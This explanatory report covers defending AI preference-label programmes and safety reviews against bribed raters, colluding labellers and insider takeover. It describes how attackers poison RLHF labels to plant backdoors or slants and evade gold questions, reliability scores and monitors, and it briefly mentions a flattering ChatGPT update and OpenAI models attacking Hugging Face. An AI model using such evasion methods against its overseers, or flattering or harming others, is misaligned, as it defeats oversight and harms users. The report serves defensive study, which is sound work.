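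The example programme could instead have experts check 400 approved answers from each round of training. The experts would have reference material and no time limit, and they would not see the model's argument where the answer makes sense without it. At 15 minutes per answer, this would take 100 hours each round. A sample of that size would usually reveal a rise in wrong answers from 18% to 26%, the change in the reading example. If raters' approval is rising while the experts find no improvement, the developer should stop training on those labels until it knows why.

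## Combining labels so that a few corrupted raters matter little

Some corrupted raters will get past every check, and honest raters will still make mistakes. A vendor can limit the damage by having several people judge the same comparison, testing raters on gold questions, and giving less weight to those who do badly. These methods work well when the right answer is clear and the corrupted raters act separately, but they help much less on hard comparisons or when many raters make the same mistake.

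### Random assignment

Random assignment costs almost nothing, and most of the other methods depend on it. Suppose ten of the example programme's 1,000 raters work for the same attacker, and three raters judge each comparison. If the platform picks the three at random, two or more of the attacker's raters will judge the same comparison in only about 0.03% of cases, or about 54 of the 200,000. If raters could choose their own tasks, the ten could arrange to judge the same comparisons as often as they liked.

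Combining labels gives less protection when the pool of raters is small. If only 50 raters are qualified to judge the 10,000 medical comparisons, and they include all ten of the attacker's raters, about 980 of those comparisons will go to at least two of the ten. The vendor should therefore check specialists' identities more strictly than other raters'. It should also avoid picking all three raters for a comparison from one team, because a corrupted team lead may have recruited several members.

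### Several raters per comparison

Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right this often:

| Raters per comparison | All honest | One always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 94% | 82% |

The 64% is the chance that both honest raters are right (0.8 × 0.8), so a panel of three with one corrupted member does worse than a single honest rater, who is right 80% of the time.

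Panels look much stronger if honest raters never err. If a share q of all raters are corrupted, a majority of three gets this share of comparisons wrong:

share wrong = 3q² − 2q³

To corrupt 5% of the comparisons, an attacker would need 50 of the 1,000 raters if each comparison has a single label, about 135 with panels of three, and about 190 with panels of five.

Real raters make mistakes, which quickly weakens the protection. The next table shows how many extra comparisons end up wrong if ten of the 1,000 raters always choose the worse answer.

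| Accuracy of honest raters | One rater per comparison | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 54 | 1 or 2 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 590 | 150 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 1,560 | 1,260 |

In the bottom row, tripling the number of labels barely reduces the errors the attacker adds. Two honest raters with 80% accuracy disagree on 32% of comparisons, and whenever they do, a corrupted third rater casts the deciding vote. The ten corrupted raters also label three times as many comparisons as before. Panels still halve the honest raters' own mistakes, from 20% to 10%.

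Extra raters protect best where careful people nearly always agree. The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr planted required labels favouring the more harmful of two answers, and honest raters would usually choose the other one. An attacker who wants a model to lean slightly towards one company's products can target only close comparisons, where honest raters often disagree and a majority vote offers little protection.

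### When raters make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that raters err independently. Colluding raters can share prompts in a private chat to find out when two of them are on the same panel, and choose the worse answer only then. They then never lose a vote, and the honest third rater seems to have made a mistake. Random assignment still limits ten such raters to about 54 comparisons.

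Raters who copy the same chatbot have a similar effect without coordinating. If 100 raters do this, about 2.8% of three-person panels will include at least two of them, or roughly 5,600 comparisons. If 500 do, the chatbot's answers will determine half of all comparisons.

Misleading answers are an even bigger problem. At the 65% approval rate from the timed reading experiment, a majority of five raters approves a wrong answer 76% of the time, and adding raters pushes this towards 100%.

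High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two raters who always give the wrong answer to a question with two possible answers agree perfectly. They also describe a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard names. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions change how raters judge, causing many raters' labels to shift together.

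### How many gold questions it takes

Gold questions don't rely on other raters, so they can expose a mistake that the majority shares. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question looks like ordinary work and has an answer that is certain. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. To find candidates, they used a reward model to select the comparisons on which its confidence was highest. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. They suggest that experts then check the selection. This check matters here because a reward model trained on slanted labels could pass the slant on to the gold questions.

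They also tested 90 raters on the platform Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary comparisons were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones.

The number of gold questions needed depends on how often the rater is wrong. Suppose honest raters miss 5% of gold questions by accident, and the vendor wants to fail at most 1% of honest raters and catch at least 90% of bad ones.

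| How often the bad rater is wrong | Gold questions needed | Mistakes that fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 |
| Half the time (random clicking) | 9 | 3 |
| 20% | 57 | 8 |
| 10% | About 350 | About 28 |

The last row is out of reach, because each rater in the example programme supplies only 200 labels.

That row also describes someone who is wrong on only one subject. A rater who reverses every medical comparison but is as accurate as everyone else on other subjects has an overall error rate of just under 10%. Twenty gold questions spread across all subjects would include about one medical question, and one mistake isn't enough evidence of an attack. Two medical gold questions would catch this rater, so the vendor should include some on each subject an attacker is likely to choose. Two questions would rarely catch a rater who reverses only a quarter of medical comparisons, since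 that person would miss both only about 8% of the time. A gold question can reveal a secret trigger only if it happens to contain that trigger.

An attacker can also answer every obvious comparison honestly and slant only the close ones, which majority voting protects least.

Raters may also change their behaviour in response to the test. Liu and colleagues proved that when raters do just enough to pass, the test's errors fall only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the errors by a little more than half. If raters' effort were fixed, the errors would fall exponentially with n.

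A vendor that mainly wants accurate labels may need far fewer test questions. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculated that the best number is roughly the square root of the number of labels each person supplies, which is about 14 here. They derived this rule for estimates of quantities such as prices, so it applies only loosely to a choice between two answers. If raters fail the test by making four or more mistakes, 14 questions catch 97% of random clickers, but only 30% of raters who are wrong 20% of the time.

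Gold questions also become less effective as workers learn to recognize them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag gold questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can collectively identify gold questions when a large batch contains only a few. The vendor therefore needs a steady supply of new ones.

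### Estimating each rater's reliability

When raters overlap, a vendor can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who developed it for medical records. For preference labels, it works like this:

1. Guess the better answer to each comparison by majority vote.
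2. Treat those guesses as true, and count how often each rater chooses A when A is better and how often they choose B when B is better.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that A is better in each comparison, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, the vendor takes the share of all comparisons in which A is better and multiplies it by each rater's chance of voting as they did if A were better. It does the same for B, then compares the two results.

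Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories, in which category 1 is correct for 20% of items. Two raters choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2.

| | If category 1 is correct | If category 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| How common the category is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that rater 1 says "1" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that rater 2 says "1" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that rater 3 says "2" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
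| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Category 2 has an 89% probability of being correct, although it lost the vote. If both categories were equally common, the probability would still be 66%, because the third rater is more reliable than the other two.

The method can learn from a rater who is always wrong by reversing their vote, and it ignores a rater who clicks at random. If a panel has two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time and a third who is always wrong, just ignoring the third raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 64% to 80%, with ties settled by a coin toss.

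*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to preference labels, with "tie" as a third possible answer. In a dataset with 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.646, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.33. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had judged very few comparisons, so a vendor shouldn't dismiss someone over a low score alone.

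The effect on the trained models was usually positive but often small. On a test of difficult requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO won 46.6% of its matches against a reference model, up from 43.7%. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. None of these experiments included an attacker.

Huang and colleagues also gave split votes less weight in training. If the raters are equally reliable and the formula's scaling setting is 1, a two-to-one vote gets about 61% of the weight of a unanimous one. An outvoted corrupted rater can therefore still weaken the vote's effect on training.

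### How an attacker can exploit reliability scores

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Colluding raters break this assumption. If they often label the same comparisons, the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy and lowers the estimated accuracy of honest raters who disagree. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the method can't separate truth from lies when too many raters are adversarial.

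A patient attacker can do harm alone. Suppose a skilled rater is right about everything except medical comparisons, which make up 5% of the work, and always reverses those. The rater's measured accuracy is 95%. If a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is better, their vote has this weight:

weight = ln [accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

A rater with 95% accuracy gets a weight of 2.94, and one with 80% accuracy gets 1.39. On a medical comparison, the attacker's vote outweighs the votes of two honest raters, whose combined weight is 2.77. The weighted vote is therefore always wrong on these panels, while a simple majority would have been right 64% of the time.

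The vendor can prevent this by capping the weights so that no rater can outvote two others. Separate scores for each subject would also help in principle, but a rater's medical score would be imprecise because only about ten of their 200 labels are medical comparisons, or about 30 if panels of three triple everyone's work.

### Methods that give raters no reason to lie

A developer could estimate what each rater values and combine those values, instead of taking a vote on each comparison. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters try to steer the result. The paper calls a method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by labelling dishonestly.

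Proofs show that two existing methods are not strategyproof and that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In one example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains far too much influence by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

Preventing this completely can make the model much less beneficial. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the average benefit that the best possible model would give people, or 0.1% for 1,000 raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. This worst-case result doesn't predict what would happen in an ordinary project.

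Kleine Buening and colleagues get around it by accepting a small incentive to lie and making stronger assumptions. They assume that each rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as caution or length, and that a model can be adjusted on each feature separately. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median across raters. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within those margins.

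Taking the median limits how much a rater can shift the combined score by exaggerating. If nine raters value caution at 5 and a tenth claims to value it at 1,000, the average is 104.5 but the median is still 5.

The cost in accuracy depends on the number of raters k, the number of features d, and the number of labels per rater n. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the possible models, the shortfall is at most about

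√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The example programme has 1,000 raters with 200 labels each. Even with a single feature, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 71, so the guarantee is useless. Reducing the second term to 1 would take a million labels per rater. Treating each of the 40 teams as one rater with 5,000 labels reduces the second term to 0.57, but real models need many more features. The method may work better than its guarantee suggests, but the paper proves theorems and doesn't test it on a language model.

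*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two simpler strategyproof methods. People can vote separately on each decision the model will face, so no one gains by exaggerating. Or the developer can pick a person at random and follow their preferences, which gives ten corrupted raters out of 1,000 a combined influence of 1% on average. Both methods assume the developer already knows each person's preferences.

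A strategyproof method keeps bribed raters from gaining extra influence by exaggerating, but it doesn't exclude them, so a large enough group of them can still control the result.

### Training that resists reversed labels

A developer can also change how the model learns from the labels, without changing the labels themselves. The October 2026 paper *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* builds on the fact that reversing some labels would do more damage than reversing others. In its simplified version of DPO, the developer can calculate each label's potential effect before training. The main method removes the labels with the largest potential effect, without trying to identify which ones an attacker reversed. A gentler version keeps them but reduces their weight.

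The researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on the original labels, with zero meaning no difference.

| Training method | Random labels reversed | Most influential labels reversed | Labels chosen to reach the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Remove the most influential 30% | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
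| Remove them and penalise drift from the starting model | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correct for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

No method did best against every attack. The correction for random errors worked very well on random errors but did much worse than no defence against the two deliberate attacks. Removal alone made results slightly worse under the goal-directed attack, because it caught only 42% of the reversed labels. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty, which gave 0.130 without removal.

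Reversing 30% of the labels would take 300 raters in the example programme with single labels. In smaller tests on three datasets, the researchers also reversed 5%, equal to 50 raters. The versions with a penalty ended up at least about twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. Removal alone didn't beat ordinary DPO on any dataset. These defences may be useful against a very large attack, but a vendor worried about ten raters would probably lose more accuracy than it saved by using them.

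The developer must also guess how many labels are bad. Removing 30% of an unattacked dataset moved the model 0.018 from the original. The main experiments used a simple model that scores answers by fixed features, so the figures may not carry over to a full language model.

### Whether these methods silence honest minorities

A method that gives less weight to unusual votes can't easily distinguish a corrupted rater from an honest one with an unusual view. Suppose 15% of raters honestly prefer a different answer to a question about religion or family life. If one rater labels each item, their preference appears in 15% of the labels. If each label is instead the majority vote of three raters, it appears in only 6%, and with five raters, in less than 3%.

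Filtering can also change the results a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many labels don't express a real preference, so keeping every label isn't neutral either.

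To catch careless raters without removing honest dissenters, a vendor can check whether raters agree with themselves instead of with the majority. It can show someone the same comparison a week later with the answers in the opposite order. A rater who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier choice, while one with a firm minority view will not. But an attacker can be just as consistent as an honest dissenter. If a bribed rater and an honest one cast identical votes, no calculation on the votes alone can separate them, and the vendor would need other evidence, such as links between raters' accounts.

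Huang and colleagues respond that their estimated "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. This only partly addresses the objection, because a rater who regularly disagrees with the others still loses influence.

A better approach is to treat questions of fact and value differently. Whether a drug dose is safe has a right answer, so a majority vote and reliability scores make sense. For a question of taste or morals, the vendor can keep the full split, such as two votes to one, and leave those comparisons out of raters' reliability scores. The split still includes the attacker's votes, but their share is small if few raters are corrupted.

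The developer can also limit how much any individual or group loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to choose the model that benefits people most on average within such a limit. Such a limit could stop a large majority from overriding a small group on something that matters greatly to it. However, an attacker who needs 135 raters to corrupt 5% of the whole programme needs only about seven in a protected group of 50. Groups with guaranteed influence therefore need stricter identity checks.

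### The price in labels

The vendor can get the same result as a three-person majority with an average of fewer than three labels per comparison. It starts with two raters and adds a third only when they disagree, since a third vote can't change a unanimous result. If each rater is 80% accurate, two raters disagree on 32% of comparisons, so the average is 2.32 labels.

The table compares the cost of each layer with the example programme's original 200,000 labels.

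| Layer | Extra labels | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | None | Raters can't pick their tasks |
| 14 gold questions per rater | 14,000 | Writing and replacing the questions |
| 57 gold questions per rater | 57,000 | The same, on a larger scale |
| Two raters, with a third if they disagree | 264,000 | Slower results |
| The same, on the most sensitive tenth | 26,400 | No overlap elsewhere |
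| Five raters on everything | 800,000 | Minority views nearly disappear |
| Reliability scores | None beyond the overlap | May discard many more comparisons as ties |
| Removing influential labels, sized for ten corrupted raters | None | Discards 2,000 labels |

Discarding ties can remove a lot of data. In the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, the share of comparisons treated as ties rose from about 12% to between 29% and 32%. A similar rise in the example programme would remove another 34,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

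If a label takes three minutes and raters earn $15 an hour, each label costs $0.75. Having two or three raters label every comparison would add $198,000 to a labelling bill of $150,000. Random assignment, 14 gold questions per rater, and extra raters on the most sensitive tenth of comparisons would add 40,400 labels, or about $30,000. That combination is a reasonable starting point for most vendors. An attacker who learned which subjects had extra raters would target the others, so the vendor should also send a random 5% of the remaining comparisons to a second rater, and to a third where the two disagree. This would add about $9,000.

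## Protecting safety reviewers and the people who approve

Majority votes and reliability scores work because many people judge many similar comparisons, but the example programme's ten safety reviewers make only a handful of judgements, and each release happens once. One mistaken approval can expose every user to a fault, even if the 200,000 labels were good. If an attacker sends each reviewer a personalised phishing message, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will click, so the reviewers need the strictest logins and the closest insider checks. These measures don't stop a reviewer from approving a dangerous model by honest mistake.

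No published study seems to have measured how often people who review AI models miss serious faults. The nearest evidence comes from X-ray screening, medicine and open-source software.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Most of what a safety reviewer reads is harmless, which makes the harmful items harder to notice. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures and varied how often a tool was there.

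| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second session was a test, which may explain some of the gap.

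Reading a model's logs is different from searching a picture, and a reviewer can use search tools or take longer over a doubtful case, so the exact percentages don't carry over. But reviewers probably also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. A vendor that tests its reviewers on a set in which half the cases contain a fault will probably overestimate how well they do at work.

### Why reviewers trust automated verdicts

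Nobody can read every log from a large model, so reviewers rely on software, often another language model, to pick out and summarise the suspicious ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept advice from software even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong.

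| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

A more recent trial found a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases along with advice from a language model. Doctors who saw only sound advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw some deliberately flawed advice scored 73%. All of them had taken a course on using AI, so such training doesn't remove the problem. The raters Shi and colleagues studied also corrected far fewer of an AI's mistakes after seeing its suggestions.

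Because of automation bias, an attacker who can alter the monitoring software's instructions, or the model that writes the summaries, may not need to deceive any reviewer directly. In the example programme, changes to the monitor should therefore need the same approval as changes to the gold questions. Reviewers should also read some raw logs that the monitor marked as harmless.

### How a stranger gained control of xz Utils

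An attacker can also win a gatekeeper's trust and then take over the gatekeeper's job. This happened with xz Utils, a free file-compression program that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years before the attack, unpaid and largely alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Someone using the name Jia Tan sends the project a small, harmless improvement |
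| April–June 2022 | Accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complain about slow progress and press Collin to add a maintainer |
| June 2022 | Collin mentions long-term mental health problems and says Jia Tan is practically a co-maintainer already |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan begins adding changes to the program directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release and becomes a contact for Google's automated bug-finding service |
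| July 2023 | Jia Tan has that service switch off a feature that the backdoor will later use |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan hides a backdoor in files that look like test data and releases it |
| March 2024 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, finds the backdoor and warns the public |

Freund found the xz Utils backdoor while trying to work out why some logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, not while reviewing the code. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems. If it had reached the stable versions, it could have given the attacker control of a great many servers.

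Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The accounts used to complain had almost no other history, so many investigators think they belonged to the same attacker, but this is unproven.

Ten salaried reviewers are better placed to resist pressure than one exhausted volunteer, because they have colleagues to consult. But a review team with a long backlog could face similar pressure if product managers complain about delays and a helpful contractor offers to take over the release paperwork. A probation period wouldn't necessarily expose a patient attacker, since Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years. A vendor should respond to complaints about slow reviews by assigning people it has chosen and vetted itself, never by giving authority to whoever volunteers. Someone outside the review team should decide who becomes an approver.

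### Independent first judgements

Each reviewer should record a verdict and the main reason for it before seeing what colleagues or the monitoring software concluded. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate facts such as crime figures. When the students could see each other's estimates, their answers became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group.

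Discussion is still necessary, because each reviewer may know something the others don't. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with the important facts split among their members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Members tended to talk about what they all knew. If the example programme's reviewers each cover a separate area, they should therefore read each other's written findings before they meet.

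The written verdicts become a formality if reviewers agree on them informally beforehand. Signs of this include identical wording, months without anyone changing their mind after a discussion, or no disagreement at all.

### Two-person approval

Suppose two reviewers must both approve a release, and each misses 30% of rare faults. If they work independently, both miss a fault 9% of the time. If the second reviewer copies the first one's decision half the time, that rises to 19.5%. If the second always copies, it is 30%, the same as with one reviewer.

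Breast screening provides some evidence that a second reader helps. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled earlier studies of computer aids and second readers. When two people read each mammogram and a third reader or a discussion settled disagreements, screening found about 8% more cancers and called back about 6% fewer women.

Hospital medication checks show that a second person can easily stop checking independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital give 3,563 doses that required a double-check. For 92.5% of these doses, two nurses checked, but one had told the other what to expect. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. Among the doses that required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

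The second approver should therefore start from the evidence, not from the first approver's form. Picking both approvers at random makes bribery harder and stops someone who wants a quick approval from asking the most agreeable colleague. If two of the ten reviewers were corrupt, a random draw would pick both of them once in 45 releases on average.

Requiring two approvals also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound releases, at least one of the two will object to about 10%. A third reviewer should examine these disputes, and a manager under pressure to launch should not be able to settle them alone.

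### Planted test cases

Airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. The tests keep screeners used to finding weapons and show their employer how many they miss.

Screeners may get better at searching for rare threats after practicing, with feedback, on bags that often contain them. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues had 125 newly trained American screeners search simulated bags in which threats were rare, then a set in which half the bags contained one, with feedback. When threats became rare again, the screeners did better than they had at first. The study didn't show how long the improvement lasts.

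Suppose one log in 100 in the example programme contains a serious fault. Adding ten logs with planted faults to every 100 would raise the share of faulty logs to 10%. In the first picture experiment, a rise of that size cut the miss rate from 30% to 16%. The extra logs would also add about a tenth to the reviewers' work. If the whole team missed 15 of 50 planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 19% and 44%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank ten individuals.

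Good results on planted cases don't guarantee that reviewers will catch a real attack. American airports were already using projected images in 2015, when leaked results showed that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted logs, just as raters learn to recognise gold questions. The vendor should therefore base new planted logs on recent incidents and occasionally test the whole process, for example by submitting a faulty model for approval in a system that can't release anything.

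Attackers also have reason to steal the list of planted cases. A corrupted manager could dismiss a real fault by claiming it was only a test. One person outside the review team should keep the list and wait until the reviewer has recorded a verdict before confirming that a case was planted.

### Rotation and protected time

Rotation means changing which reviewers handle which product, so that nobody has years to build a relationship with one reviewer. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), Abbink ran a laboratory game in which players could bribe officials. Bribes were smaller when players faced a new official each round than when they dealt with the same one throughout. But a newcomer knows less about the product, so the example programme could replace one of the two approvers at each release and keep the other for a second release.

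The evidence on how tiredness affects reviewers is unclear. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in England covering mammograms from about 1.2 million women. In half the batches, the second reader went through the cases in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired during the same cases. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. Those readers worked in short batches under established rules, so we can't infer from the trial how tiredness affects someone who reads logs until midnight before a launch.

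A protected review period is still worth having because it prevents an attacker from creating urgency. It could last five working days, starting only when all the evidence is available and restarting if the developer changes the model. The protection stops working once exceptions become routine, so the vendor should count them and report the number to someone senior.

### A reporting line outside the product team

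Some testers of the flattering ChatGPT update felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A reviewer who works for the person responsible for the launch date has even less chance of stopping a release.

The best evidence that independence changes what reviewers report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their results. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several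 things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Safety reviewers should report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, and that person should be able to go directly to the board. The arrangement has failed if managers regularly overrule their objections without writing down why.

Staff also need an approved way to raise concerns outside the company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The dispute may make other reviewers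 more cautious about speaking to outsiders. An attacker could also deceive reviewers by posing as a safety organisation that wants to hear their concerns. A published list of approved outside contacts would help with both problems.

### Confirming unusual requests through a second channel

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call in which everyone else was a fake, made to look and sound like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers worth about $25 million before he checked with head office and learned of the fraud. Checking before the first transfer would have prevented the loss.

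When someone asks reviewers to skip a test, approve early or add a new approver, they should call that person to confirm, using contact details already on file. One case can't show how often this works, but a call takes only a few minutes. Reviewers tend to stop calling when senior people take it as an insult. Executives could prevent this by occasionally sending an improper request themselves and thanking the reviewer who questions it.

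### What outside assessors add

A company can also bring in reviewers it doesn't employ. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) describes assessments with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

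Assessors who work inside a company can examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the recent attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

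In an earlier review, METR (2026) gave a second opinion on Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but wrote that Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. A reviewer who only had to approve or reject the report might never have distinguished the conclusion from the evidence given for it.

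The assessors are more independent than Gujarat's auditors were in one important way. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But the companies still choose their assessors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties would worry a financial auditor, though they don't prove that METR's findings are biased.

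The four organisations at OpenAI also differ in their independence. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that assessors have no other significant business with the companies and keep full editorial control. It also asks companies to use several assessors and let them publish their disagreements. This would be a larger-scale version of independent first judgements.

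### What the companies can still withhold

Neither company can simply stop its assessors from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, but both can remove evidence. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

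Even narrow categories can cover a great deal. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence means.

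OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week project as "not comparable" to employee-level access. The table lists the terms that Transluce and Apollo Research have described.

| Question | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| How long? | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| What can OpenAI remove? | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
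| What else limits publication? | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What can the assessor disclose? | Refused requests, and removals that affected its conclusions | Refused confirmations, and how removals affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because some of the most serious problems may arise before release. But Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't hide them from everyone.

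Assessors also have limited access to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

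The companies can also affect when findings are published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use. But if the model is already on sale, users bear the risk in the meantime. A fixed deadline would limit this risk, especially if the board received the findings on the first day.

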